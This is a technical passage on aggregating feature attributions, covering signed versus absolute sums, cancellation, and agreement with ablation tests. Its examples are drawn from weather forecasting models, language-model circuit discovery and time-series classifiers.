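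The reported gains in stability need careful interpretation. On one classifier, ResNet101, the largest change in the attributions under small perturbations was about 8,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG. That measure doesn't correct for the size of the attributions, which can be very small for ERIG because it spreads the output change over all the pixels. On a relative measure, ERIG scored 1.07 and IG 30.3, a factor of 28. SERIG scored 41.6, worse than IG. Making the weights nearly equal is also an easy way to get stability, since equal weights don't depend on the gradients. Myana and colleagues found that attributions became less faithful when $\tau$ was too high.

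The weights cause further problems when ranking weather variables. An input that the model doesn't use has a gradient of zero, but its weight is still positive because $\exp(0) = 1$. For example, if the output is $x$ and rises from 0 to 1, an unused second input gets 0.42 of the change at $\tau = 3$, whereas IDGI gives it zero. The weights also depend on units, because a gradient per pascal isn't comparable with a gradient per metre per second unless the inputs are standardised. And if all the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, the weights are almost equal, so a variable with 37 pressure levels gets about 37 times the score of a variable with a single surface field.

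## At which stage should the absolute value be taken?

None of the methods in the previous section removes cancellation without giving up something else, so most analysts compute ordinary attributions and take absolute values at some point while adding them up. The adding usually happens in several stages. A language model represents each word as a vector of hundreds of numbers, so IG produces hundreds of attributions per word. An analyst adds these into one score for the word, then adds the scores across positions in the text, then averages over many texts. In a weather study, the stages are locations, time steps and forecasts. The analyst can take the absolute value before any of these stages or after the last one.

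### Earlier absolute values give larger scores

Suppose an analyst sums attributions in a fixed order of stages and takes the absolute value after one of them. Taking it before that stage instead replaces $|\sum_j b_j|$ with $\sum_j |b_j|$ in every group, where the $b_j$ are the numbers the stage adds up. By the triangle inequality, no group's result gets smaller. The later stages only add or average these results, so the final score can't fall. The same holds when the absolute value is moved several stages earlier.

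Let $A_{i,l}$ be a variable's attribution at location $l$ in example $i$, with $n$ examples. Then

$$\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_l A_{i,l}\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big|\sum_l A_{i,l}\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_l |A_{i,l}| .$$

The middle expression averages the sizes of the signed sums, and the one on the right averages the absolute sums.

Here are some invented attributions for wind, in °C, on two days at two locations:

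| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | +5.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 |
| Day 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Taking the absolute value of each attribution first gives wind a score of (7.0 + 2.0)/2 = 4.5. Taking it for each day, after adding the locations, gives (3.0 + 2.0)/2 = 2.5. Taking it only at the end, after averaging the days as well, gives 0.5. If humidity contributes +1.5 °C at both locations on both days, it scores 3.0 whatever the order, so wind ranks above humidity by the first calculation and below it by the other two.

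A fourth option is to average over the days first, to draw a map of mean attributions, and then add the absolute values over locations. This gives 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, which ranks wind first again. The inequality places both 2.5 and 3.5 between 0.5 and 4.5, but it doesn't determine which is larger. Swapping the days and locations in the table would swap the two scores. The description "we took absolute values after the first sum" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what the first sum was over.

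On an average day, wind as a whole moves the forecast by 2.5 °C in one direction or the other, while the absolute contributions of individual locations add up to 4.5 °C. The 3.5 °C includes only the effects that a location has consistently from day to day. The 0.5 °C is wind's average net effect.

### The usual SHAP summary

The standard way to rank features with SHAP is by their mean absolute value over examples. If $\phi_{i,v}$ is the SHAP value of feature $v$ in example $i$, the score is

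$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\phi_{i,v}| .$$

A feature that raises the output in some examples and lowers it in others keeps its full score, but the formula can't undo cancellation within whatever the analyst defined as one feature. In a model without interactions, the SHAP values of the whole wind field in the table would be +3.0 and −2.0, and the score would be 2.5. If each location were a separate feature, the scores would be 3.0 and 1.5, which add up to 4.5. An analyst could truthfully report either 2.5 or 4.5 as the "mean absolute SHAP value" for wind.

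Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, use IG and a version of SHAP to explain classifiers that estimate the probability of dementia from speech transcripts. Each occurrence of a word gets its own score, which depends on the surrounding text. For each word, they average the signed scores over its occurrences to show whether it tends to support a prediction of dementia, and average the absolute scores to show how strongly it influences the prediction in either direction.

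Averaging over occurrences also makes a word's score independent of how often it appears. A word that occurs 100 times with a score of 0.01 each time has a smaller mean than one that occurs 10 times with a score of 0.05, but a larger sum (1.0 against 0.5). However, a rare word can rank high from only a few occurrences. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde therefore kept only words that appeared at least 10 times and in at least five transcripts on average. Lowering these limits to five occurrences and three transcripts gave similar results.

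### Before or after averaging over prompts

Research on the inner workings of language models offers the most evidence about the order of operations. Researchers describe a model as a network of components joined by connections, which they call edges, and look for the circuit, the set of edges that carries out a particular task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to score every edge $e$ as

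$$s_e = (a_e^{\text{corr}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_e} L ,$$

where $a_e$ is the vector that passes along the edge, on a clean prompt or a corrupted one, and $L$ measures performance on the task. The dot product adds up the coordinates of the vector with their signs. They then take the absolute value, average over many pairs of prompts, and keep the edges with the highest scores. The method is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

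Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, average the signed scores over prompts first and take the absolute value only when choosing edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also selects edges by absolute effect, on the grounds that a complete circuit should include edges that harm performance. Taking the absolute value at selection keeps an edge whose average effect is clearly negative. But it doesn't recover an edge that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half, because that edge's average is already near zero.

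*AtP* uses both orders. It defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimates it as the average of the absolute estimated effects. By the inequality above, the second quantity is at least as large as the first if the individual estimates are exact. This makes sense because *AtP* uses the estimates to list candidates and then checks each one with real interventions, so an estimate that is too high only leads to an unnecessary check.

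*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much edge scores vary between prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean with exact interventions, and often larger than the mean with EAP's estimates. If signed scores were normally distributed, a standard deviation of half the mean would give a cancellation fraction of under 1%, and one equal to the mean would give about 14%. On this rough calculation, much of the cancellation between prompts comes from errors in EAP's estimates rather than from the model. Taking absolute values early keeps those errors as well as the real effects.

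Some studies compute more than one version instead of choosing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) computes a signed total over the whole dataset, along with a variant for interactions that might cancel between examples. The variant computes attributions for the absolute value of the target's activation instead of the activation itself. By the chain rule, this multiplies each attribution by the sign of the target's activation. An influence of +1 on a positive target and one of −1 on a negative target then add up to 2 instead of 0. But influences of +1 and −1 still cancel if the target is positive both times, so the variant prevents less cancellation than taking the absolute value of every attribution.

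### What counts as one unit?

Wu and colleagues state a property that helps to decide where signs should stay. When a network's output is the sum of several branches, and resetting one branch changes the output more than resetting another, the first branch should get the larger absolute score. They prove that IG can violate this property when applied to activations inside a network. IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, although the activation may not change at a steady rate along the path. A variant called conductance weights each gradient by the activation's actual change at that step and satisfies the property.

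Taking absolute values inside a branch would also violate the property. Suppose one branch carries contributions of +5 and −5, and another carries +1 and 0. Resetting the first leaves the output unchanged, while resetting the second changes it by 1. Summing absolute values gives 10 for the first and 1 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. So when components can only be kept or removed together, their signed attributions should be summed before the absolute value is taken.

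*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the absolute value one stage earlier than this. It groups a language model's edges, scores each group by the sum of its edges' absolute attributions, and selects whole groups. A group of edges with large opposing effects will therefore rank high, even if removing the whole group would hardly change the output. This score is reasonable for finding groups that contain influential edges, but risky for predicting a group's overall effect.

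Averaging over prompts can also mix different circuits, a problem that taking absolute values does not solve. Wu and colleagues identified circuits separately for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so an average over both groups describes neither well.

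### Cancellation across token positions

The same edge operates at every position in a prompt, and circuit studies usually add its scores over positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They ranked the model's edges twice with EAP. The first ranking added absolute scores over all positions and prompts. The second added signed scores over positions, took the absolute value for each prompt, then added over prompts. They measured how much of the top of one list was missing from the other. As a control, they compared rankings that used the same method on different subsets of the data.

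An absolute sum can also have the opposite fault, favouring an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. To see how often this might happen, they compared the absolute sum with a ranking that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt.

| Part of the ranking | Signed against absolute sum | Control | Maximum against absolute sum | Control |
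|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

All the differences from the controls were statistically significant. The choice between a sum and a maximum changed the ranking about as much as the choice between signed and absolute scores. These figures show that the rankings differ, but not which one is right.

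When cancellation gives an edge a low rank, that rank is correct if a circuit has to include or exclude the edge at all positions together and the positions don't interact, as with the whole wind field. Haklay and colleagues describe the low rank as an error, but the problem is having to make the same choice at every position.

Their method, PEAP, drops that restriction and scores each edge separately at each position. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Circuits that could include an edge at only some positions matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. This is good evidence for choosing edges by position, though it doesn't separate the benefit of avoiding cancellation from the benefit of leaving out positions where an edge does nothing.

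Prompts of different lengths make this harder, because the fifth token may be a subject in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into spans with the same role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add an edge's signed scores within each span, then average these signed sums over prompts. Opposite effects in different spans no longer cancel, but those within a span, or in the same span of different prompts, still do.

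### Sums, maxima and the norms between them

Switching from a sum to a maximum can hide a component whose effect is spread over several positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaced activations in a language model at all 34 token positions at once and found that the attention component of layer 18 had a major effect, though it hadn't stood out when the researchers looked at single positions. They suggest that its small contributions at several positions add up. A ranking by maximum would probably have missed it.

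The absolute sum and the maximum are the two ends of a family of scores,

$$\Big(\sum_l |A_l|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which gives the absolute sum for $p = 1$ and approaches the largest absolute value as $p$ grows. The L2 norm, with $p = 2$, lies between them. Take an edge with a score of 10 at one position and another with a score of 1 at each of 20 positions. The absolute sums are 10 and 20, the L2 norms are 10 and about 4.5, and the maxima are 10 and 1. None of these scores lets opposite signs cancel. They differ in how much credit they give for being spread out.

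### Why did a later study find less cancellation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing A B C D and, later, A B C. When the researchers summed each edge's signed scores over positions, only 7% to 13% of the absolute total cancelled.

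This doesn't contradict the 17.1% for GPT-2 small, because one percentage is the share of attribution that cancels and the other is the share of a shortlist that changes. A small loss can change a shortlist if scores are close. For example, an edge with an absolute sum of 10.5 that loses 7% to cancellation drops below one with 10.0 that loses nothing.

The studies also differ in ways that could affect the amount of cancellation itself:

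- **Fewer positions.** The clean and corrupted prompts in the copying task were identical until the repeated sequence, so only five positions had any attribution, and 64% to 74% of it was at the position where the model makes its prediction. This limits cancellation, but not by enough to explain the result. For each edge, either the positive or the negative total has to come entirely from the other positions, which hold 26% to 36% of the attribution, and cancellation removes twice the smaller total. Up to 52% to 72% could therefore have cancelled. The positions must mostly have agreed in sign as well.
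- **A different gradient.** The Pythia study used EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path. EAP uses a single gradient, and errors in it may flip some signs.
- **A different order of operations.** Haklay and colleagues took absolute values separately for each prompt. The Pythia study had one score per edge and position for a whole run, so opposite effects in different prompts had already cancelled before it measured the absolute total.

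Neither study separates these explanations. The Pythia results also suggest that we shouldn't read much into a change in the top-ranked edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for common and rare words that shared only some of their edges, yet a circuit found with one kind of word generally worked for the other. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Two rankings can therefore differ in 17% of their top edges and still lead to circuits that perform the same task.

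### Finding contributors before adding them up

An analyst who wants signed totals can still use absolute values to decide what goes into them. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do this in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They train helper networks that break the model's internal activity into features, such as one that responds to a cat's eyes. They then trace which earlier features contributed to a chosen one. An image has 1,024 positions and the text 512, and a feature can be active at many of them.

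They begin with one backward pass through the model, which gives the attribution of every earlier feature at every position. They keep each attribution whose absolute value is at least 0.001, trace the most influential of these back in turn, and stop after at most 1,000 backward passes. They then add up each feature's signed attributions over positions. This shrinks the graph by a factor of about 12 for image features and 6 for text features, and leaves the total attribution unchanged. If they had added over positions first, a feature with large effects that cancelled would not have entered the graph, and they wouldn't have traced its causes.

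The order of these steps delays cancellation but doesn't prevent it. Mazur and colleagues point out that a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another still ends up with a small signed total. They then prune the graph by the size of these totals, so a feature that survived the search can be removed at this stage. They store a map of where each feature was active, but activations in their method are never negative, so the map doesn't show where the feature helped and where it hurt. They judge from the maps that cancellation wasn't the main limitation for the features they studied.

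### From a word's vector to a word's score

In a language model, the earliest stage is combining the attributions of the coordinates of each word's vector into one score. An analyst can average them, which ranks words in the same order as the signed sum, or take their L2 norm, which ignores signs.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the two in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They reasoned that a good explanation of a multilingual model should highlight matching words in a sentence and its translation. They matched the words of English sentences with those of their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, then calculated the rank correlation between the matched words' attribution scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

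| Method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The norm was far better for IG and gradient times input, which are signed, but made no difference for the absolute gradient, which is not. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from removing the signs rather than from squaring the numbers.

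But the test measures consistency, and a score can be consistent without explaining the prediction. Layer activation, in the last row, did better than IG even though it measures only how active the model's neurons are, not how they affect the output. A norm may agree across languages partly because it reflects how large a word's vector is.

Work on plain gradients also favours the norm. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared several ways of scoring words, including the mean, the L1 norm (the absolute sum) and the L2 norm of the gradient. According to *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), the L2 norm was the most faithful at finding words that a BERT classifier had learned to use as shortcuts. This result doesn't carry over directly to IG, where the signed sum of a word's attributions is its net contribution to the output. The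 mean of a plain gradient instead describes the effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount, which has little to do with any real word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used the L2 norm of each token's IG vector, but it compared IG with a method that doesn't integrate along a path and didn't test the norm against the mean.

Using the norm with IG also has a mathematical drawback, because the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a word's vector differs from the baseline by (1, 1) and the average gradient is (1, −1). The two attributions are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of about 1.41. If we rotate the coordinate axes by 45 degrees and adjust the model to compute the same outputs, the difference becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and the gradient $(0, -\sqrt{2})$, so both attributions and the norm are 0. The signed sum is 0 in both cases, because a dot product doesn't change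 when the axes rotate.

Rotating the axes is not a concern when each input is a separate weather station, such as Zurich or Lyon. The coordinates of a word's vector, however, usually have no separate meaning, and changing a word changes all of them together. For IG, that is a good reason to add the coordinates' attributions with their signs and to take the absolute value, if at all, only after each word has a single score.

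## Which ranking agrees with what happens when inputs are removed?

If a forecast depends on a variable, replacing that variable's values should change the forecast. Researchers therefore compare attribution rankings with the results of such replacements, called ablations. But they can replace a whole field, a single location or a chosen set of values, and they can measure the change in the forecast or in its error. These choices can determine in advance whether signed or absolute scores agree better with the ablation results.

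### Two weather models and 24 variables

The April 2026 study that proposed paying weather station owners by absolute attribution includes a large test of this kind. The researchers computed attributions for six-hour forecasts from two AI weather models, FourCastNet and SFNO. FourCastNet is a vision transformer, which processes the map in patches, and SFNO treats fields on the globe as combinations of waves. The forecast targets were near-ground temperature, east–west wind and sea-level pressure in each of five cities (Zurich, London, Berlin, Madrid and Oslo). That gave 30 combinations of model, city and target, each with 60 dates between March 2021 and December 2022.

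For each combination, they ranked the 24 variables the models share by the absolute sum of their IG attributions. They then ranked them again by how much worse the forecast became when they replaced a variable's entire field with its climatological mean. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Attribution method | SFNO | FourCastNet | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
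| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.385 | 0.520 |
| Gradient times input | 0.484 | 0.375 | 0.430 |
| Plain gradient | −0.157 | −0.216 | −0.186 |

For SFNO, the correlation with IG was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 combinations. For FourCastNet, it was significant in only 8, and in none of the five cities when the target was temperature.

On average, 71% of IG's top five variables for SFNO and 76% for FourCastNet were also among the five most damaging to remove. Random rankings would give 21%. The single top variable matched much less often, 47% of the time for FourCastNet and 20% for SFNO, even though SFNO had the better overall correlation.

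The researchers also ranked the variables on the first 30 dates and compared that ranking with ablation results on the last 30. The correlation was about the same as before for FourCastNet (0.401) and somewhat lower for SFNO (0.556). The agreement therefore extends to dates not used for the ranking, though all the targets are European and all the forecasts cover six hours.

Two of the three researchers disclose that they co-founded WiHi, an association developing a weather platform, and sit on its board. The research question came partly from WiHi's work on how to pay participants. WiHi has issued no tokens or equity, but the two researchers may receive some if it does.

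### Absolute values do not make scores comparable

The negative correlations for plain gradients show that dropping the signs isn't enough to produce a faithful ranking. A gradient leaves out how far the input is from its usual value.

Suppose the wind is 5 m/s above average with a gradient of 0.4 °C per m/s, and the pressure is 1,000 pascals above average with a gradient of 0.002 °C per pascal. Each contributes 2 °C, yet the wind's gradient is 200 times as large. Multiplying each gradient by its input corrects for this difference in scale, while taking absolute values does not. This is why even the simple product of gradient and input, which needs only a single backward pass, reached 0.430.

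The difference between methods almost disappeared when the researchers ranked places instead of variables. They added the absolute attributions of all variables at each of 468 grid points across Europe, then perturbed the inputs around each point. The 20 points with the highest IG scores accounted for 61.7% of the total damage, compared with 65.0% for the best possible choice of 20 points and 61.8% for the points chosen by plain gradients. Choosing points by distance from the city, without any attribution, reached 60.8%, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of signs.

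### What does replacing a whole field measure?

The study's main text argues for absolute sums but doesn't compare a signed ranking with ablation results. A short calculation suggests that the signed ranking could have agreed with ablation better than the absolute ranking.

Let $y$ be the observed value and $e = F(x) - y$ the error of the forecast. Assume that the variables do not interact and that the IG baseline is also the replacement value. Replacing variable $v$ then lowers the forecast by exactly $S_v$, so the absolute error rises by

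$$U_v = |e - S_v| - |e| .$$

If the forecast was perfect, $e$ is zero and $U_v = |S_v|$, so the test reproduces the signed ranking. In the city example, the absolute ranking would then look entirely wrong.

Real forecasts have errors, which can hide or reverse the effect. The city forecast is 15.8 °C. The table shows how much replacing each field raises the error for three observed temperatures.

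| Observed temperature | Wind | Pressure | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8 °C (perfect forecast) | +0.2 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| 16.8 °C (forecast too cold) | +0.2 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| 14.8 °C (forecast too warm) | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

When the forecast is too warm, removing a variable that raised it can make it more accurate. In the last row, removing pressure reduces the forecast error by 0.4 °C, although the model's use of pressure hasn't changed.

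Over many dates, these effects partly average out. If errors of a given size are equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the sign of $S_v$, the average rise is

$$\max\big(|S_v| - |e|,\; 0\big) .$$

For an error of 1 °C, that gives 0 for wind, 0.6 for pressure and 1.0 for humidity. The order still follows the signed ranking, but variables whose net effect is smaller than the usual forecast error all score about zero, so their order depends on noise.

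This may help explain why the researchers found almost no correlation (0.02) between attributions and ablation results for individual stations when both came from the same single forecast. They think noise in the ablation results is part of the reason, and recommend averaging 10 to 15 forecasts.

The calculation doesn't explain how an absolute ranking could reach 0.655 on a test that seems designed for the signed ranking. Most variables may lose about the same share of their attribution to cancellation, which would make the two rankings similar in practice. The main text doesn't report the cancellation fractions that would show this.

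Interactions are another possibility. Suppose a rainfall model computes

$$F = 2 w_a h - w_b + 0.5 p ,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the wind at two locations, $h$ is humidity and $p$ is pressure. All four go from 0 at the baseline to 1 today. IG gives the two wind values attributions of +1 and −1, so wind has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 2. Pressure has 0.5 on both measures. Replacing the whole wind field lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, a change of 1, while replacing pressure changes it by 0.5. Wind matters more here even as a whole field, and only the absolute sum puts it above pressure. The signed sum falls short because IG credits humidity with half of the product, although the whole product vanishes when the wind does.

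The rank correlation rose by 0.32 when the researchers used an IG baseline that differed from the replacement value. They see this as evidence that the agreement doesn't come from arithmetic shared by the two calculations, which is reasonable for absolute sums. For signed sums in a model without interactions, a different baseline could only lower the correlation, because agreement is already perfect when the baseline equals the replacement value.

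There is some evidence about how strongly the models' inputs interact, but it is hard to interpret. Removing several stations together did 75% to 80% as much damage as the separate removals combined in FourCastNet, and 96% as much in SFNO. The researchers attribute the shortfall to neighbouring stations that supply overlapping information. However, if stations push the forecast in opposite directions, removing them together would also do less damage than the separate removals combined, even in a model without interactions.

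### Removing values together or one at a time

A similar question has come up for time series, where researchers rank individual measurements instead of whole variables. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) studied a network that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. The records contain 32 kinds of measurement and come from MIMIC-III, a public database.

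They ranked the measurements by IG in two ways. The signed ranking puts measurements with the largest positive attributions first and those that opposed the prediction last. The unsigned ranking uses absolute value. They also included Extrmask, a method that learns which parts of the input to keep.

Their first test masks the top 10% of measurements all at once and counts how many predictions stay the same. A good ranking should change many predictions, so lower is better. The second test, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the top measurements one after another and adds up the changes along the way:

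$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1 .$$

Here $x_k$ is the record after $k$ removals, $F$ gives the probability of each class, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after joint masking | CPD over 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| IG, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| IG, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
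| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |

The signed ranking agrees with the results of the first test much better than the unsigned ranking does, but the unsigned ranking does better on the second. Both rankings are computed from the same set of one network's attributions.

Each result follows almost directly from the design of the test. In a model without interactions, removing a set of input values together changes the output by the sum of their signed attributions. A ranking that starts with the largest positive attributions maximizes that sum. Removing the values one at a time and adding up the absolute changes gives the sum of their absolute attributions, which a ranking by absolute attribution maximizes.

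The city example shows the difference when an analyst removes only four of the twelve values:

| Values removed | Change when removed together | Sum of the changes one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The four largest in size (all wind) | 0.2 °C | 9.8 °C |
| The four largest positive | 7.3 °C | 7.3 °C |

For any set of values, the joint test measures the size of the signed sum, and the cumulative test measures the absolute sum. Choosing between the tests therefore raises the same question as choosing between the sums.

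Jang and colleagues regard the joint test as flawed, showing that it can favour a poor ranking whose effects all point the same way over a perfect ranking with mixed signs. They also show that merely setting IG's negative values to zero can produce what looks like a record score. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find every measurement that affects the prediction. But the joint test comes closer to answering a doctor who asks which measurements together account for a prediction of death.

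They acknowledge that a ranking can raise its CPD score by alternating between positive and negative values. This happens because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are the sum of four contributions, +2, +2, −2 and −2, which gives a starting probability of 0.5. Removing them in alternating order, starting with a positive one, moves the probability to 0.12, back to 0.5, to 0.12 and back to 0.5, for a total change of 1.52. Removing both positive contributions first moves it to 0.12 and then 0.02, and removing the negative ones returns it to 0.5, for a total of 0.96. The alternating order scores 58% higher, although all four contributions are equally large.

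Jang and colleagues say that methods with signed scores should not use the signs to arrange the order in this way. That rules out deliberate alternation, but a ranking by absolute value will sometimes alternate between positive and negative scores by accident, which could explain part of its lead over the signed ranking.

A companion test to CPD removes the lowest-ranked values first, so a small total change in the output is better. It showed that Extrmask and a related method tended to give zero to measurements that opposed the prediction, even though removing those measurements changed the output considerably.

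Results on artificial data are more mixed. In one dataset, Jang and colleagues knew which of three features determined the label at each moment. ContraLSP, another mask-based method, recovered these features much better than IG, scoring 0.85 against 0.43 on how many it found. But IG had the higher CPD, 0.196 against 0.158. Their explanation is that a network may not use the features that generated the label. That is possible, and it's a good reason to test the model instead of the data, but it also means that a high CPD can't confirm that a method has found the features that determined the label.

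### The replacement value can change the result

The results of all these tests depend on what replaces the removed values. In the intensive-care study, IG's CPD over 50 removals was 0.342 with zeros as replacements and 0.172 with averages.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, describe how a replacement value can mislead. If a classifier has learned to associate zero with one class, replacing important values with zeros strengthens a prediction of that class instead of weakening it, however good the attributions are. They tested two kinds of network on four standard datasets and found that removal worked well for some classes and barely at all for others. The replacement strategies with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes.

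They suggest subtracting a penalty for such differences. Suppose removal works perfectly for one of two classes, scoring 1, and has no effect for the other, scoring 0. The average of 0.5 looks reasonable, but the penalty is half the difference between the classes, which is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

A weather model has no classes, but a similar problem arises. Replacing today's pressure with its long-term average while leaving a storm's winds in place creates an atmosphere that the model never saw in training. The forecast may then change because the input is strange, not because the model relied on today's pressure. Replacing the value at a single location can be just as unnatural, since it creates a jump in an otherwise smooth field. These effects may differ between whole-field and local tests, so an analyst should try more than one replacement value before concluding that either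 sum is responsible for a poor result.

### Single values and whole fields in one weather model

Lucatelli and colleagues tested their tool on both scales, using the graph-based weather model they examined for Hurricane Laura. They replaced inputs with their training-data averages and measured how far the forecast moved, in standard deviations of the target variable. This measure doesn't use observations, so forecast error can't hide or reverse an effect the way it can in the test on SFNO and FourCastNet.

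They ran three tests:

- They removed single input values, starting with the largest absolute attributions.
- They removed whole fields, starting with the largest attribution shares.
- They removed each of the 166 fields on its own and correlated the resulting change in the forecast with the field's attribution share.

They repeated the tests for 50 random forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors. For comparison, they removed inputs in random order and in order of their size. They never removed the value of the target variable at the target point six hours earlier. The model copies that value straight to its output, so removing it would have made any ranking that put it first look good.

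The attribution rankings found influential inputs better than both comparison rankings did. For whole fields, the order by size overlapped with the order by attribution, so the two might have performed similarly. In the third test, however, attribution shares were better than the size of a field's values at predicting which fields would change the forecast.

The single-value test is particularly encouraging for absolute scores. It removes the values together, so opposite effects can cancel. This puts a ranking by absolute value at a disadvantage, but that ranking still did better than the alternatives. The third test is also harder for an absolute sum than it looks, because without interactions the change from removing a whole field is $|S_v|$, not $M_v$.

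Still, Lucatelli and colleagues compared absolute scores only with random order and input size, so a signed ranking of the fields might have done better or worse. They also used Pearson's correlation, which depends on the sizes of the numbers and not just their order. If one field dominates both lists, as the earlier temperature field dominated the attributions for Hurricane Laura's temperature forecast, the correlation can be high even if the other 165 fields are ranked poorly.

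Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, ran a simpler deletion test on a Korean rainfall model. They removed the regions with the highest attribution values from radar images and chose IG over the other attribution methods because performance fell fastest when they ranked regions by IG. This test also leaves the question open, because they did not compare signed with absolute rankings.

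### Testing each sign separately

Cancellation is not a problem when all the removed values have the same sign. In the city table, removing the four largest positive values together gave 7.3 °C, as did removing them one at a time.

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) take this approach with a network that classifies time series. The network gives each moment two scores, one for how much it supports the predicted class and one for how much it opposes it. The researchers test the two scores separately and compare them with scores from other methods, including IG.

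For the supporting scores, they keep only the highest-ranked moments, train new networks on them and measure the accuracy. They vary the share kept from 0% to 100% and calculate the area under the accuracy curve. On brain recordings labelled with sleep stages, the area was 84.0 for TimeSliver, 83.2 for IG and 62.7 for random scores. On recordings of animal sounds, it was 63.7 for IG, below the 67.9 for random scores. Retraining avoids feeding a network inputs unlike any it has seen, but it measures how much information the chosen moments contain for a new network, which isn't quite the same as how much the original network relied on them.

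To test the opposing scores, they mask the top moments without retraining. If the scores are right, the network should become more confident in its prediction. On the sleep data, masking the top 2% raised the predicted class's raw score by an average of 0.26 with TimeSliver's choices and 0.16 with IG's, and lowered it by 0.11 with random choices. The standard deviations were large, at about 0.2.

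No method raised the score by more than 0.02 on animal sounds or engine diagnosis data. Pandey and colleagues conclude that most of these samples contained no opposing moments. The methods may instead have failed to find them, and this test can't distinguish the two explanations.

One TimeSliver experiment bears on the choice of sum. To score a moment, TimeSliver adds up many small contributions from inside the network, and the supporting score keeps only the positive ones. This resembles the positive total $P_v$, apart from rescaling. Taking absolute values instead, which resembles using $M_v$, lowered the measure of explanation quality by 13%. Moments with strong opposing contributions then ranked as high as those with strong supporting ones. The absolute sum was therefore worse than the positive total for finding evidence in favour of a class, even though both avoid cancellation.

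### An experiment that would compare the sums fairly

A fair experiment would compare both rankings with both kinds of removal. For each variable, an analyst can calculate

$$W_v = |F(x) - F(x_{-v})| \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_v = \sum_l |F(x) - F(x_{-v,l})| ,$$

where $x_{-v}$ is the input after replacing the whole field, and $x_{-v,l}$ is the input after replacing only the value at location $l$. In a model without interactions, and with the same baseline throughout, $W_v$ equals $|S_v|$ and $L_v$ equals $M_v$. Each sum should therefore win one of the two tests. If a sum loses the test that suits it, interactions are strong enough to matter, and the analyst learns that the simple reading of that sum fails for this model.

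The change in the forecast is a better measure here than the change in its error, for the reasons shown in the table of observed temperatures. An analyst who cares about accuracy can record both. To combine dates, the analyst should average the sizes of the signed sums, the absolute sums and both removal effects.

If signed and absolute sums agree on most variables, both will correlate with ablation about equally well, so an overall correlation could easily miss the difference between the rankings. A more informative test would count how often each sum agrees with ablation on the pairs of variables that the two sums put in opposite orders. Reporting the results by cancellation fraction would show whether the signed sum gains or loses most where theory predicts it should.

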